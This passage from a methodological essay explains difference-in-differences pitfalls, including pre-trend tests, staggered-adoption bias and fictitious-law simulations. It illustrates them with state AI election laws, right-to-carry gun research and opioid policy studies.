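The check also often misses a real divergence. In *Pre-test with Caution*, Roth took 12 papers from three leading economics journals and calculated how steep a steady divergence would have to be for the usual test to detect it half the time. In the worst case, a divergence of that size would have caused an error larger than the effect the paper had estimated, and a 95% confidence interval would have contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

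For example, suppose a law does nothing, and the data are equally noisy one year before it and one year after. A steady divergence between the regulated and unregulated places adds the same amount to both years' comparisons. If the test on the earlier year detects the divergence half the time, the estimate for the later year will also look statistically significant half the time, ten times the 5% that researchers think they are accepting. Dropping every study that fails the test can make the results less accurate, because the remaining studies include those in which chance hid the divergence. Roth found that dropping them increased the error in most of the 12 papers.

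Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025), in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*, conclude that checking for diverging trends is still probably worth the added distortion, because it catches at least some of them. Roth also warns that his sample may be unrepresentative, since journals may favour papers in which the test found nothing. Researchers can improve the test by assuming a large divergence until the data show that it was small, so that noisy data count against the study instead of in its favour.

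Researchers can also restrict the comparison to similar states, for example by comparing Republican-leaning states only with each other. This helps if politics affects how fast campaigns adopt AI, but it biases the estimate if the law itself changes the characteristic used for matching. For example, matching states on how much their campaigns spend on AI tools would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

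### Allowing for some divergence

Instead of treating parallel trends as either true or false, a researcher can ask how wrong the assumption would have to be to overturn the result. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, turn this into a calculation. It builds on earlier work by Manski and Pepper on laws that let people carry concealed guns. The researcher finds the largest divergence between the groups before the law and assumes that the divergence afterwards was at most M times as large:

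|δ| ≤ M × (largest earlier divergence)

Suppose the largest earlier divergence was half a point. With M = 1, δ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the effect lies between −2.5 and −1.5 points. With M = 2, the range is −3 to −1. The range reaches zero only at M = 4, so the law could have failed to reduce AI content only if the groups diverged at least four times as fast after it as they ever had before. In history B, where the earlier divergence was 2 points, the range is −4 to 0 at M = 1. Ranges in real applications are wider because they also allow for chance variation in the estimates.

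M is a judgement, and a reader who disagrees with it can substitute another value. Basing the bounds on past trends is a bigger weakness. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) warns that when earlier trends are uninformative, the observed divergence can be tiny while the later one is large, so the bounds are narrow but miss the true effect. This is a risk with AI content that was near zero everywhere in the earlier period. The paper favours a fixed limit chosen by the researcher, although that limit can also be too small.

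Two extensions address complications that are likely with AI laws. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, derives bounds for cases where people also react before the law starts. Liu (2025), in *Cohort-Anchored Robust Inference for Event-Study with Staggered Adoption*, shows that the bounds can mislead when researchers pool states that adopt at different times, and instead analyzes each group of states that adopted at the same time separately.

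### When states adopt in different years

States rarely pass the same law at once. To handle many states and years, researchers have usually estimated a two-way fixed effects regression:

Y_it = α_i + φ_t + β × D_it + ε_it

Y_it is the outcome in state i in year t. The state effect α_i captures everything about a state that stays constant, and the year effect φ_t captures whatever changes equally in all states. D_it is 1 if the state has the law that year and 0 otherwise, β is the estimated effect of the law, and ε_it is the remaining variation. With two groups and two periods, β equals the difference-in-differences estimate.

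With staggered adoption, β can be badly wrong even when trends are parallel. Abadie and colleagues give an example with two states. Suppose the states pass a law requiring labels on AI-generated adverts, and neither would have any labels without it. The law adds 1 label per hundred adverts in its first year and 4 in its second, as campaigns get used to it.

| Labels per hundred adverts | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
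|---|---|---|---|
| Early state (law from year 2) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Late state (law from year 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From year 1 to year 2, the late state is a proper comparison, and the estimate of (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1 is correct. From year 2 to year 3, the late state adopts the law and the early state serves as its comparison. But the early state's labels are still rising because of its own law, so the estimate is (1 − 0) − (4 − 1) = −2. The regression averages the two estimates to give −0.5, a negative effect, even though the law increased labelling in both states.

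The same result follows from the weights in the regression. Roth and colleagues show that the weight on each outcome is proportional to D_it minus a prediction of D_it, which is the state's average of D plus the year's average minus the overall average. For the early state in year 3, the prediction is 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6. That is more than 1, so the outcome gets a negative weight even though the state has the law. The three outcomes under the law end up with weights of 1, −0.5 and 0.5:

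(1 × 1) + (−0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 1) = −0.5

This example comes from De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018), which shows that early adopters are the most likely to receive negative weights. The reversal can happen in either direction. *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026), which uses overdose deaths to explain the problem, notes that the estimated effect can be positive even if the true effect is negative in every state and year, so a policy that reduced deaths everywhere could appear to increase them.

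Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. In data on state minimum wages, *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) found that about 20% of the regression's weight came from comparisons with states that had already raised theirs. Those comparisons gave an average estimate of −0.006, while comparisons with states that had not gave +0.006. Abadie and colleagues are less worried. They studied laws adopted by American states between 1969 and 1985 that let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. The regression gave an effect of −0.22 divorces per 1,000 people a year, close to the −0.28 they got by estimating the effect for each year since adoption and averaging. They think the two estimates were close partly because many states never changed their law in that period and so remained available for comparison.

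Their yearly estimates also show why a single average can be uninformative. Divorces rose by about 0.3 per 1,000 for the first seven years, probably because unhappy couples had been waiting, but eventually fell to about 0.4 below what they would have been without the reform. An AI law could cause a similar early rise, for instance if a reporting duty led companies to disclose a backlog of incidents.

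Callaway and Sant'Anna's *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018) offers the best-known remedy. It estimates a separate effect for each group of states that adopted in the same year g, in each later year t:

Effect(g, t) = [change from year g − 1 to year t in states that adopted in year g] − [change over the same years in states still without the law in year t]

States that already have the law never serve as comparisons. In the example, this method gives the correct effect of 1 for the early state in year 2. It gives no estimate for year 3, because both states have the law by then. If a third state never adopted the law and stayed at zero, the method would recover all three effects, which are 1 and 4 for the early state and 1 for the late one. The researcher then averages them with weights chosen in advance, and equal weights give an average of 2.

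The method is less precise because it discards comparisons. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) notes that the newer estimators often have higher variance than the old regression. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), a survey of these methods, does not regard negative weights as "necessarily disqualifying", since every available method relies on some approximation. *Assessing Bias and Precision in State Policy Evaluations* (Griswold, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods in simulations based on opioid deaths, using policies whose effects grew, faded or came and went, and no method performed best in every case. Since the newer estimates are now easy to compute, a study of staggered laws should at least report them next to the regression and explain any large gap.

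### State laws on AI in elections

Laws on AI-generated election content are among the few AI rules that many states have adopted at different times. By the end of 2025, 26 states had such a law. Texas and Minnesota prohibit certain content, and the other 24 require a label. Most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, and many apply only in the last weeks or months before an election.

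*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) covers websites, emails and X posts from 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025 for offices from mayor to US senator. Pangram, a commercial detector, scored each text from 0 (no AI assistance) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini classified each image as AI-generated or not. The tools flagged 7.6% of the texts and 6.1% of the images.

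The study estimated the laws' effect with a two-way fixed effects regression, using each candidate's AI score as the outcome. It counted a candidate as regulated if the election took place after the state's law took effect, and adjusted for incumbency, party, funding, special elections and, where available, the district's political leaning. Fourteen states went from unregulated to regulated during the period. The study excluded about 5,800 candidates who had no usable content.

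| Candidates | Estimated effect on AI score | 95% interval | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All offices | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 | 7,175 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 | 817 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 | 6,205 |
| Municipal | 0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 | 144 |

The pooled result is too imprecise to count as evidence that the laws had no effect. Candidates for state houses of representatives had an average score of 0.057 in 2024, and the pooled interval includes both a reduction as large as that whole average and an increase of about 40%. The laws could have nearly eliminated AI content or made it noticeably more common.

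The federal interval excludes zero, but the state estimate is nearly as large and the two intervals overlap almost entirely. This is weak support for Gueorguieva and colleagues' description of the association as confined to federal candidates. Even if the laws did nothing and the four groups of candidates were independent, there would be about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95^4) that at least one group's interval would exclude zero.

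The federal estimate is also suspiciously large. The reduction of 0.035 is more than half the average score of US House candidates in 2024, which was 0.062. Laws against deceptive material seem unlikely to cut ordinary AI-assisted writing by that much.

The federal data contain very little before-and-after information. The sample has 870 House candidates in 2024, but only 6 in 2023 and 12 in 2025, and all the Senate candidates ran in 2024. If a state appears in only one year, its state effect absorbs everything about it, including its law. The three House seats contested in 2023 were in Rhode Island, Utah and Virginia, and only Utah had an election law by November 2024. None of the states that held special House elections in 2025 had changed status since the previous year. The federal estimate therefore appears to depend on one state, Utah, and the two candidates who ran there in 2023. Abadie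 and colleagues show that standard errors tend to be too small when an estimate depends on few states, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow.

The appendix describes nine alternative versions of the federal regression. Leaving the scores untransformed gives −0.035 again, dropping the laws that apply only briefly gives −0.034, and using House races alone gives −0.037. Defining regulation by a separate record of which law applied to each race gives a larger estimate, −0.063. These checks show that the result does not depend on a few technical choices, but they all use the same small set of elections. The study reports no test of trends before the laws and no estimator designed for laws adopted at different times.

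A second model compared candidates across states after adjusting for their characteristics. Candidates under prohibition laws used more AI content than candidates without a law, with scores 0.009 higher (95% interval 0.002 to 0.015), or about 15%. The difference for disclosure laws was 0.003. Texas and Minnesota had their prohibitions throughout the period, so the model cannot separate the effect of a prohibition from other differences between those two states and the rest. Legislators may also have acted because AI content was already common there.

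The detectors add further error. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested the image detector on 340 images that earlier research had labelled, half of them as AI-generated. It disagreed with the labels on 21.7% of the images, flagging about 10% of those labelled real and missing about 33% of those labelled AI-generated. The detector flagged only 6.1% of campaign images, so its false alarm rate must be below 10% for those images, but nobody knows how far below.

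If the errors were the same in all states and years, they would shrink the estimate without changing its sign. With a false alarm rate a and a miss rate m,

measured share = a + (1 − a − m) × true share

In a difference-in-differences, the constant a cancels out and the estimate equals the true effect multiplied by 1 − a − m. With a = 0.10 and m = 0.33, a true reduction of 2 points would appear as a reduction of 1.1. But a law may also change the error rates. Candidates who fear a penalty could edit AI text until detectors no longer recognise it, and the law would then seem to have reduced AI content that it had only hidden. According to the appendix, the regression's outcome comes from tweets, emails and website text, so errors in text detection probably matter more here than errors in image detection. The study cites evaluations in which Pangram rarely flagged human writing as AI, but posts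 on X are short and therefore harder to classify.

The main problem, which even perfect detectors would not solve, is that the study measured the amount of AI content, while the laws target deceptive content. A disclosure law could put a label on every deceptive image without changing the amount of AI content. A prohibition could eliminate deepfakes of opponents while candidates used more AI for policy pages and fundraising emails. The study found no labels on 505 X posts with images flagged as AI, but it did not judge whether those images were deceptive, so the law may not have required any. It also left out video, where a convincing fake might do the most damage, and material from outside groups, which the laws also cover.

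Gueorguieva and colleagues say that their estimates are "not evidence that the laws caused candidates to change their behavior", and offer them as a baseline for later elections. The November 2026 elections could make that baseline much more useful, because every House seat was up for election again and at least six states that had no law in November 2024 had adopted one: Kentucky, Montana, Nevada, North Dakota, Rhode Island and South Dakota. A researcher could compare the change in those states with the change in states that still have no law, leaving out the states that adopted laws earlier. The comparison would be better still if people coded a sample of images and videos as deceptive or not, without knowing which state each came from.

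### Other AI rules that differ between states

Difference-in-differences works best when many states have a rule and many do not, and when the rule mainly affects people in the state that adopted it. The frontier AI laws meet neither condition, because only three states have them and the models are the same everywhere. New York City's hiring law doesn't meet the first condition, because it covers only one city.

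Laws against sexual deepfakes are the most promising alternative. Virginia and California passed theirs in 2019, and most other states followed over the next several years. Counting recorded cases would be as unreliable as counting incident reports, because a new law encourages victims to come forward and gives prosecutors a new charge. The federal Take It Down Act also weakened the comparison group in 2025 by making it a crime in every state to publish such images, so a study would have to concentrate on earlier years.

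Researchers could eventually use this method to study restrictions on AI chatbots that offer therapy. Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed such laws in 2025. Three states are too few for a reliable comparison, but a company can block or change a chatbot for users in one state without changing it elsewhere. If more states pass such laws in different years, researchers could compare how often people use these chatbots, or seek other help, in states with and without the restriction.

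## Why studies of gun laws disagreed, and how their methods were tested

Economists have applied difference-in-differences to American gun laws since the 1990s, and their longest argument is about right-to-carry laws. These laws let people carry a concealed gun in public, either without a permit or with one that officials must issue to anyone who meets set requirements (a "shall-issue" law). Only five states had such laws at the start of the 1980s, according to a brief from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Dozens more adopted them later, in different years. Researchers had many adoptions to compare and decades of crime figures, but they still reached opposite conclusions.

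### The right-to-carry dispute

John Lott and David Mustard started the dispute with *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns* (1997). They ran a two-way fixed effects regression on crime in American counties from 1977 to 1992, with controls that included 36 variables for the age, sex and race of the population. They found that murder was about 8% lower under right-to-carry laws. They attributed this to deterrence, since criminals cannot tell which victims are armed, and estimated that states without these laws could have avoided about 1,570 murders a year by adopting them.

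In *Do Right-to-Carry Laws Deter Violent Crime?* (1998), Black and Nagin re-ran the analysis without Florida, and the effects on murder and rape disappeared. Florida's murder rate had risen sharply around 1980 and was well below its peak when the state passed its right-to-carry law in 1987. Part of the apparent benefit may have come from a decline that began before the law.

Ayres and Donohue (2003), in *Shooting Down the "More Guns, Less Crime" Hypothesis*, extended Lott and Mustard's data from 1992 to the late 1990s. Most of the laws' apparent benefit disappeared, and several estimates pointed to more crime. The original data had ended near the height of the crack epidemic, which hit hardest in the big cities of states that had not adopted the laws. Crime in those states rose faster before 1992 and fell faster afterwards, for reasons that had little to do with concealed guns. In the notation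 used for parallel trends, δ was negative in the first period, which made the laws appear to reduce crime, and positive in the second.

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the dispute in *Firearms and Violence* (2004). It re-estimated Lott and Mustard's model with data up to 2000 and found that the estimated effect depended on which years and control variables the model included. Fifteen of the committee's 16 members concluded that the evidence could not show whether the laws raised or lowered crime. The political scientist James Q. Wilson dissented on murder because most of the committee's estimates still showed a fall in murders, and he gave little weight to those that left out the controls. The majority replied that the evidence did not support his conclusion. Neither side could prove which controls belonged in the model.

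The results also depended on how many years of effects researchers added up. Ayres and Donohue had let a law change both the level of crime and its trend, and their estimates implied that crime rose at first and then gradually declined. Over five years, this came to a net increase. Moody and Marvell (2008), in *The Debate on Shall-Issue Laws*, included more years and got a net decrease. Suppose a law raises crime by 4% in its first year and the effect then drops by one percentage point a year. The yearly effects add up to +10 points over five years and −5 over ten. Schell, Smart and Morral (2022), in *Suggestions for Estimating the Effects of State Gun Policies*, a commentary from the nonprofit research organisation RAND, advise against any model in which a law's effect keeps growing forever.

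Aneja, Donohue and Zhang (2014), in *The Impact of Right to Carry Laws and the NRC Report*, found that estimates also shifted when they gave each state its own straight-line trend. Such a trend can correct for a divergence that began before the law, but it can absorb part of the law's effect if that effect builds up slowly. They also objected to the 36 demographic variables, which overlap so much that a regression can hardly separate their effects.

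In *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (2019), Donohue, Aneja and Weber used a much shorter list of demographic controls, added imprisonment and police numbers, and extended the data to 2014. With these changes, they found that violent crime rose after states adopted the laws. They also compared each adopting state with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states chosen to match its past. After ten years, violent crime was 13% to 15% higher in the adopting states than in their synthetic controls. Moody and Marvell disputed whether this result was robust, and Donohue and his co-authors rejected the criticism. Donohue and three others then studied 47 large cities and found a 29% rise in violent gun crime, according to a news digest from the NCJA, an American criminal justice association. They attributed roughly two thirds of the increase in violent crime to gun theft and weaker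 policing, neither of which is part of the deterrence theory.

Researchers even have to decide which states have the law. The Manhattan Institute brief follows a RAND database when vague statutes or court rulings make a state's status unclear. Most studies also treat permitless carry and shall-issue laws as one policy. The Rockefeller Institute's *Guns in Public* argues that these studies are therefore a poor guide to permitless carry, now the most common type of carry law.

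*Justify your model*, by Schell, Morral and colleagues, lists seven estimates of the effect on murder, published between 2005 and 2014. They range from a 5% fall to a 7% rise, although the studies used similar or identical data. Two of the estimates come from Grambsch, who found a 6% rise with fixed effects, which use only changes within each state, and a 1% rise with random effects, which also use differences between states. Because the data are nearly the same, chance explains little of this spread. Averaging the estimates would mix sound assumptions with unsound ones.

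### Testing the methods on fictitious laws

Schell, Griffin and Morral (2018), in *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths*, found a way to tell the assumptions apart. They tested each method on laws that had never existed:

1. Take the real firearm death rates of all 50 states from 1979 to 2014.
2. Pick 3, 15 or 35 states at random and give each a "law" that starts in a random month between January 1981 and December 2009.
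3. Either leave the deaths unchanged or, in the years when the law applies, raise or lower them by an amount equal to 1,000 deaths a year nationwide, about 3%.
4. Run a standard regression and record its estimate and whether the result is statistically significant.
5. Repeat this 5,000 times for every combination of effect, number of states and speed, with some laws taking full effect at once and others over five years.

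They put more than 100 methods through this procedure. In the runs that leave the deaths unchanged, every significant result is a false positive, and a sound method should produce one 5% of the time. The runs with a known effect measure power. Here are some results for laws that take full effect at once:

| Method | False positives, 3 states | False positives, 35 states | Power, 3 states | Power, 35 states |
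|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences, weighted by population | 55% | 64% | – | – |
| The same with clustered standard errors | 29% | 16% | 6% | 13% |
| Unweighted, with clustered standard errors | 18% | 7% | 6% | 26% |
| Autoregressive negative binomial | 4% | 4% | 8% | 50% |

Averaged over all conditions, the standard regression in the first row wrongly found an effect of a non-existent law 62% of the time, 12 times the intended rate. A version that uses the logarithm of the death rate, as Lott and Mustard did for crime, did so 65% of the time. These figures apply to deaths by state and would differ for crimes by county. But Aneja, Donohue and Zhang had run a similar test on right-to-carry data and got false positive rates between 22% and 73% without clustering, an adjustment the National Research Council's committee had considered unnecessary.

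The errors arise because a state's death rate this year is close to its rate last year. An ordinary regression treats 36 years of data from one state as 36 separate pieces of evidence, though they contain far less information than that, so it underestimates how much the result could vary by chance. If the standard errors were about a quarter of their proper size, one would expect a false positive rate of 62%.

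The usual remedy is clustered standard errors, which treat each state as one block and allow the years within it to resemble one another. But this correction uses the states' own data to estimate how much states vary, and three treated states provide very little information about that. Even with 35 treated states, the weighted regression gave three times as many false positives as it should have. Another popular correction, the "robust" or Huber standard error, usually made the problem worse.

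The method that did best predicts each state's deaths from its death rate the year before:

log(M_it) = log(N_it) + φ_t + γ × log(r_i,t−1) + β × (D_it − D_i,t−1) + controls

M_it is the expected number of deaths in state i in year t, N_it is the population and r_i,t−1 is the previous year's death rate. As before, φ_t is the year effect and D_it is 1 when the law applies. "Autoregressive" refers to the term for the previous year's death rate, and the negative binomial is a probability distribution for counts.

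The term D_it − D_i,t−1, known as change coding, equals 1 only in the year the law begins. This matters because last year's death rate already includes the effect of a law that was in force last year. Suppose a law immediately cuts deaths from 100 to 90, where they stay for ten years. The year-on-year change is −10 in the first year and zero in the other nine. Ordinary coding marks the law as present in all ten years, so if γ is 1, the regression averages those changes and gives an effect of −1 instead of −10. In the simulation, autoregressive models with ordinary coding understated the true effect by 73% on average. Schell and colleagues note that every earlier gun study with a term for last year's outcome had used ordinary coding.

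The autoregressive model also depends less on the control variables that had divided the National Research Council. Adding controls did not improve its predictions, but it cut the prediction error of the ordinary fixed effects model by more than a third. However, the autoregressive model can give a completely different estimate if the researcher gets the timing of the effect wrong by one year.

A method can pass this test and still mislead, because real laws, unlike the fictitious ones, do not start at random. The test shows whether a method measures chance variation correctly, but not whether something else changed at the same time as a real law.

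Even the best method had little statistical power. It detected an effect of 1,000 deaths a year 21% of the time on average, and half the time under the most favourable conditions. Schell and colleagues defend their choice of effect size by noting that ending all mass shootings would save fewer than 1,000 people a year. Researchers cannot collect more data, because the death records already cover the whole country.

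### The same test on opioid deaths

In *Moving beyond the classic difference-in-differences model* (2021), Griffin, Schuler and colleagues repeated the exercise with opioid death rates from 1999 to 2016. They assigned fictitious policies to 1, 5, 15 or 30 states and simulated effects of 5%, 15% and 25% in either direction. The classic regression gave false positives up to 67% of the time. Clustering lowered the rate to 9–17% when at least five states had the policy, and a linear autoregressive model kept it at 4–6% without correction.

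A 5% change in opioid deaths was about 700 deaths a year. The negative binomial models detected a change of that size 8% of the time, and the linear models detected it between 4% and 11% of the time. A method with a 5% false positive rate will find an effect in the right direction 2.5% of the time by chance, so these studies would have been barely better than guessing. Even with a 25% effect in 30 states, the classic weighted regression detected it only 27% of the time, compared with 73% for the weighted autoregressive model.

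The best model for gun deaths was not the best for opioids. In the opioid data, the autoregressive negative binomial model overstated effects, and Griffin and colleagues preferred the linear version for death rates. Evaluators of AI laws would therefore have to repeat the test on their own data rather than adopt the model that did best in either study.

### Why a significant result can exaggerate

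Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Suppose a law cuts deaths by 3% and a study has a 10% chance of detecting that effect, which implies a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. An estimate must be nearly twice its standard error to count as significant, so the study would have to estimate a fall of almost 9% or more. If a journal published only significant results, the falls it reported would average about 11%, more than three times the true effect.

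When three states had a fictitious law that took five years to reach full effect, 18% of the best model's statistically significant results pointed in the wrong direction. For other models, the share was as high as 37%. The best model's share fell below 1% when 35 states had the law.

Schell and colleagues compared their error rates with the methods in published gun studies and estimated that the true chance of a false positive was about one in six, not one in 20. Running many analyses makes the problem worse. At that rate, a paper that tests a useless law 30 times, on different crimes and subgroups, would contain five significant effects on average.

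### Probabilities instead of verdicts

RAND's researchers responded by replacing the significance test with Bayesian estimation. In this method, the researcher first states how plausible effects of different sizes are (the prior), then revises that judgement using the data. The result is a probability that the law raised or lowered deaths.

For each law they studied, the prior was centred on no effect and gave a 95% chance that the law would change deaths by no more than about 20% either way. On a logarithmic scale this is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose a few states' data point to a log effect of 0.20, a 22% rise in deaths, with a standard error of 0.20. The revised estimate is

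0.20 × 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.20²) = 0.04

The best estimate is now a 4% rise, with a 67% probability that the law increased deaths. The prior pulls noisy estimates towards zero, which counteracts the exaggeration described above. But with data this weak, the answer comes mostly from the prior, so a different prior would give a different answer.

*Changes in Firearm Mortality Following the Implementation of State Laws* (Schell, Cefalu and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to three kinds of law, with data up to 2016. It found a 0.87 probability that right-to-carry laws increased firearm deaths, and RAND's *Firearm Use and Storage Restrictions Associated with Reduction in Firearm Deaths* (2020) gives the estimated increase as 3%. By the usual standard, this result would have counted as no finding. For laws that penalise people who leave guns within a child's reach, the estimated fall in firearm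 deaths was 6%, with a 0.97 probability that deaths declined.

The probability of 0.87 holds only if the model is right. The estimated effect of right-to-carry laws was about the same for suicides as for homicides, which is odd for laws about carrying guns in public. People may buy more handguns once they can carry them, and some may later use those guns in suicides at home. But the similarity could also mean that the adopting states differed from other states in some way the model did not account for.

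*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to ten policies and data up to 2019. Looser concealed-carry rules were associated with 5% more firearm deaths (95% interval, 4% fewer to 15% more). Most of the other policies had similarly small and uncertain effects. But states with the most restrictive combination of laws could expect 20% fewer firearm deaths than states with the most permissive (95% interval, 4% to 33% fewer). Studying laws together increases statistical power but doesn't show which of them were responsible for the effect. An evaluator of AI rules would face the same trade-off if a state adopted disclosure, audits and incident reporting at once.

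### Grading the evidence

Since 2018 RAND has also graded the research as a whole. In *The Science of Gun Policy*, Morral, Ramchand and colleagues (2018) considered more than 100 combinations of a policy and an outcome, and found that few had been studied rigorously. The grades, from weakest to strongest, are "inconclusive", "limited", "moderate" and "supportive". Rosanna Smart of RAND told *Governing* that the top grade requires a relatively large number of studies with consistent and precise findings.

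The main conclusions of the 2018 edition did not include right-to-carry laws. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) reported limited evidence that these laws increase violent crime, and in 2023 the evidence that shall-issue laws increase it received the top grade. The fifth and final edition appeared in January 2026. According to RAND (2026), it draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first, and reports more confidence that requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce homicides. The evidence on shall-issue laws kept its top grade, according to We Are The Mighty, a military news site.

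The grades suggest that the dispute has moved a long way towards Donohue's side. They are weaker evidence than the number of studies implies, because many of the studies cover the same states and years, and some share authors. Ten papers that use the same crime figures and leave out the same important variable can all reach the same wrong conclusion.

### Limiting the analyst's choices

The right-to-carry dispute shows how much freedom an analyst has. Some gun studies contain as many as 100 estimates of a single law's effect, and researchers choose which to emphasise after seeing them all. This can bias the result even when the researchers are honest, because people look harder for mistakes in an analysis whose answer surprises them.

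Pre-registration removes much of this freedom. Researchers publish their data sources, model and main comparisons before they run the analysis, as Schell and colleagues did for the 2024 study. Pre-registration protects less when the data are old, because anyone who works on gun laws already knows roughly what happened to crime in the 1990s. It would protect evaluations of AI laws better, since most of the outcomes they would study have not happened yet.

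Another approach is to report every reasonable version of the analysis. In *Specification Curve Analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) propose plotting all the estimates in order of size, so that readers can see which choices change the result. In 1997, such a plot would have shown how much the right-to-carry results depended on Florida. But the plot also includes estimates from bad methods, and Schell and colleagues argue that researchers should discard estimates that rest on inappropriate assumptions. Researchers could do both by running the fictitious-law test first, dropping the models that fail, and reporting all the rest. Of the 25 models that RAND compared, each with its best available standard errors, only eight kept the average false-positive rate below 10%.

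### Do strict standards leave good laws unproven?

A law that saves 1,000 lives a year would fail most of the tests described here. If legislators insisted on a statistically significant result from a study with 10% power, they would reject nine out of ten laws that work, and people would die. The Trace (2024) notes that few gun policies get beyond "inconclusive" on any outcome. Opponents of a law can easily present that word as proof that the law failed.

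RAND's "inconclusive" grade rates the research on a law, not the law itself. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) says that policies without good evidence "might well be quite effective". RAND's *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't* (2022) accepts that legislators must rely on logic and weaker evidence where rigorous studies are missing. For example, they can ask whether smaller magazines could plausibly make mass shootings less deadly.

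This reply is right about the evidence, but legislators still have to decide. Estimating the probability that a law works would help them more than lowering the standard of proof, since with low statistical power many of the extra findings would be false or exaggerated. Suppose a law has an 80% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 20% chance of causing 500 extra deaths a year. On average it would save 700 lives a year (0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 500), and a legislator could reasonably vote for it without claiming proof that it works. Someone who objects to the law for other reasons, such as its effect on liberty, can accept the same figures and vote against it.

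### Fictitious AI laws

Researchers could run RAND's test on AI data before they evaluate any real rule. To measure incidents, they might count each developer's entries in the AI Incident Database for each quarter up to the end of 2025, before SB 53 took effect. They would then pick some developers at random, assign them a fictitious law and run the analysis they plan to use on the real one. If 1,000 fictitious laws produce 180 significant effects, the method has a false positive rate of about 18%. A sound method tested at the 5% significance level would produce about 50, and rarely more than 65.

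The fictitious laws need to resemble the real one. RAND gave each state its own starting date, but SB 53 took effect for every covered company on the same day, so the fictitious law should too. If the test mostly assigns laws to small companies with few incidents, it will show little about how the method performs on OpenAI or Google. Because SB 53 covers so few companies, there may be few comparable groups of companies to draw.

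The researchers could measure power by deleting each incident under the fictitious law with a probability of 20%, to simulate a law that prevents a fifth of incidents. Power would probably be low. Suppose the covered companies would have 20 incidents a year without the law and 16 with it. Even if the researchers knew the figure of 20 exactly and incidents were independent, a test with a false positive rate just under 5% would detect the change only about 19% of the time. Schell and colleagues advise against significance tests when power is below 20%, and prefer at least 50%.

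The researchers could also simulate a change in reporting. They would invent a set of incidents, then raise the share that becomes public while keeping the incidents the same, and see how their estimate of harm changes. If the estimate rises whenever companies disclose more, the method is unsuitable for evaluating a disclosure law, even if its standard errors are accurate.

Safety tests produce far more data than studies of gun laws, but researchers can still make the mistake that gun researchers made with years, which is to treat related observations as independent. Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 dangerous requests to each of ten models, five from companies under a rule and five from others, and the models comply with 10% on average. If she treats the 10,000 answers as independent, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 0.6 percentage points. But models differ for many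 reasons besides the rule. If their true compliance rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the real standard error is about 3.2 points, and she would report an effect of a useless rule roughly 70% of the time. A test with fictitious rules would reveal the problem within minutes, and she could fix it by treating each model, or each company, as a single observation.

State laws on AI-generated election material are the best place to try this, because there are more places to compare. If about 24 states still have no such law, a researcher could pick six of them at random, to match the six known to have adopted one since November 2024. She could then pretend that her six had adopted a law and compare their change in AI content with that of the other 18. With 24 states, there are 134,596 ways to choose the six. She could use these trials to settle on a method, and publish it, before looking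 at any data from the states that really changed their law.

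## Separating one rule from other changes: lessons from drug policy

RAND's fictitious-law test cannot detect other changes that coincide with a real law. American opioid research shows how much such changes can mislead an evaluator. States passed many drug laws within a few years of each other, while the drugs became deadlier.

### The cannabis result that reversed

Chronic pain is a common reason for taking both opioids and medical cannabis, so legal cannabis might reduce opioid deaths. *Medical Cannabis Laws and Opioid Analgesic Overdose Mortality in the United States* (Bachhuber, Saloner and colleagues, 2014) tested this with death certificates from all 50 states for 1999 to 2010. Three states had medical cannabis laws before 1999, and ten more adopted them by the end of 2010. The study ran a two-way fixed effects regression on the logarithm of each state's death rate from opioid painkillers,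 controlling for unemployment and three opioid policies. The death rate was 24.8% lower with a law than without one (95% interval, 9.5% to 37.5% lower), or about 1,729 fewer deaths in 2010.

In checks of the result, the researchers found no significant difference in opioid deaths in the two years before a law, and no significant effect on deaths from heart disease or septicaemia, which cannabis laws should not change. But the interval for the year before a law ran from 41% fewer opioid deaths to 74% more, so the first check could easily have missed an earlier gap as large as the supposed effect. When the researchers gave each state its own straight-line trend, the estimate shrank to 17.9% and its interval just included zero. They warned that they had not established a causal link.

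*Association between Medical Cannabis Laws and Opioid Overdose Mortality Has Reversed* (Shover et al., 2019) applied the same method to a longer period. For 1999 to 2010, the laws were associated with a 21% reduction in opioid overdose mortality, close to the original result. With the data extended to 2017, they were associated with a 23% increase.

Shover told Route Fifty (2019), a news site for state and local officials, that the early adopters were mostly in the West, where the opioid epidemic was slow to take hold. Her co-author Keith Humphreys said those states were also richer, offered more addiction treatment and jailed fewer people for drug use (Erickson, 2019, *Cannabis is not the answer to opioid overdose deaths*). The regression already removes any advantage that stays constant, so these differences matter only if they made deaths grow more slowly, as a late epidemic would.

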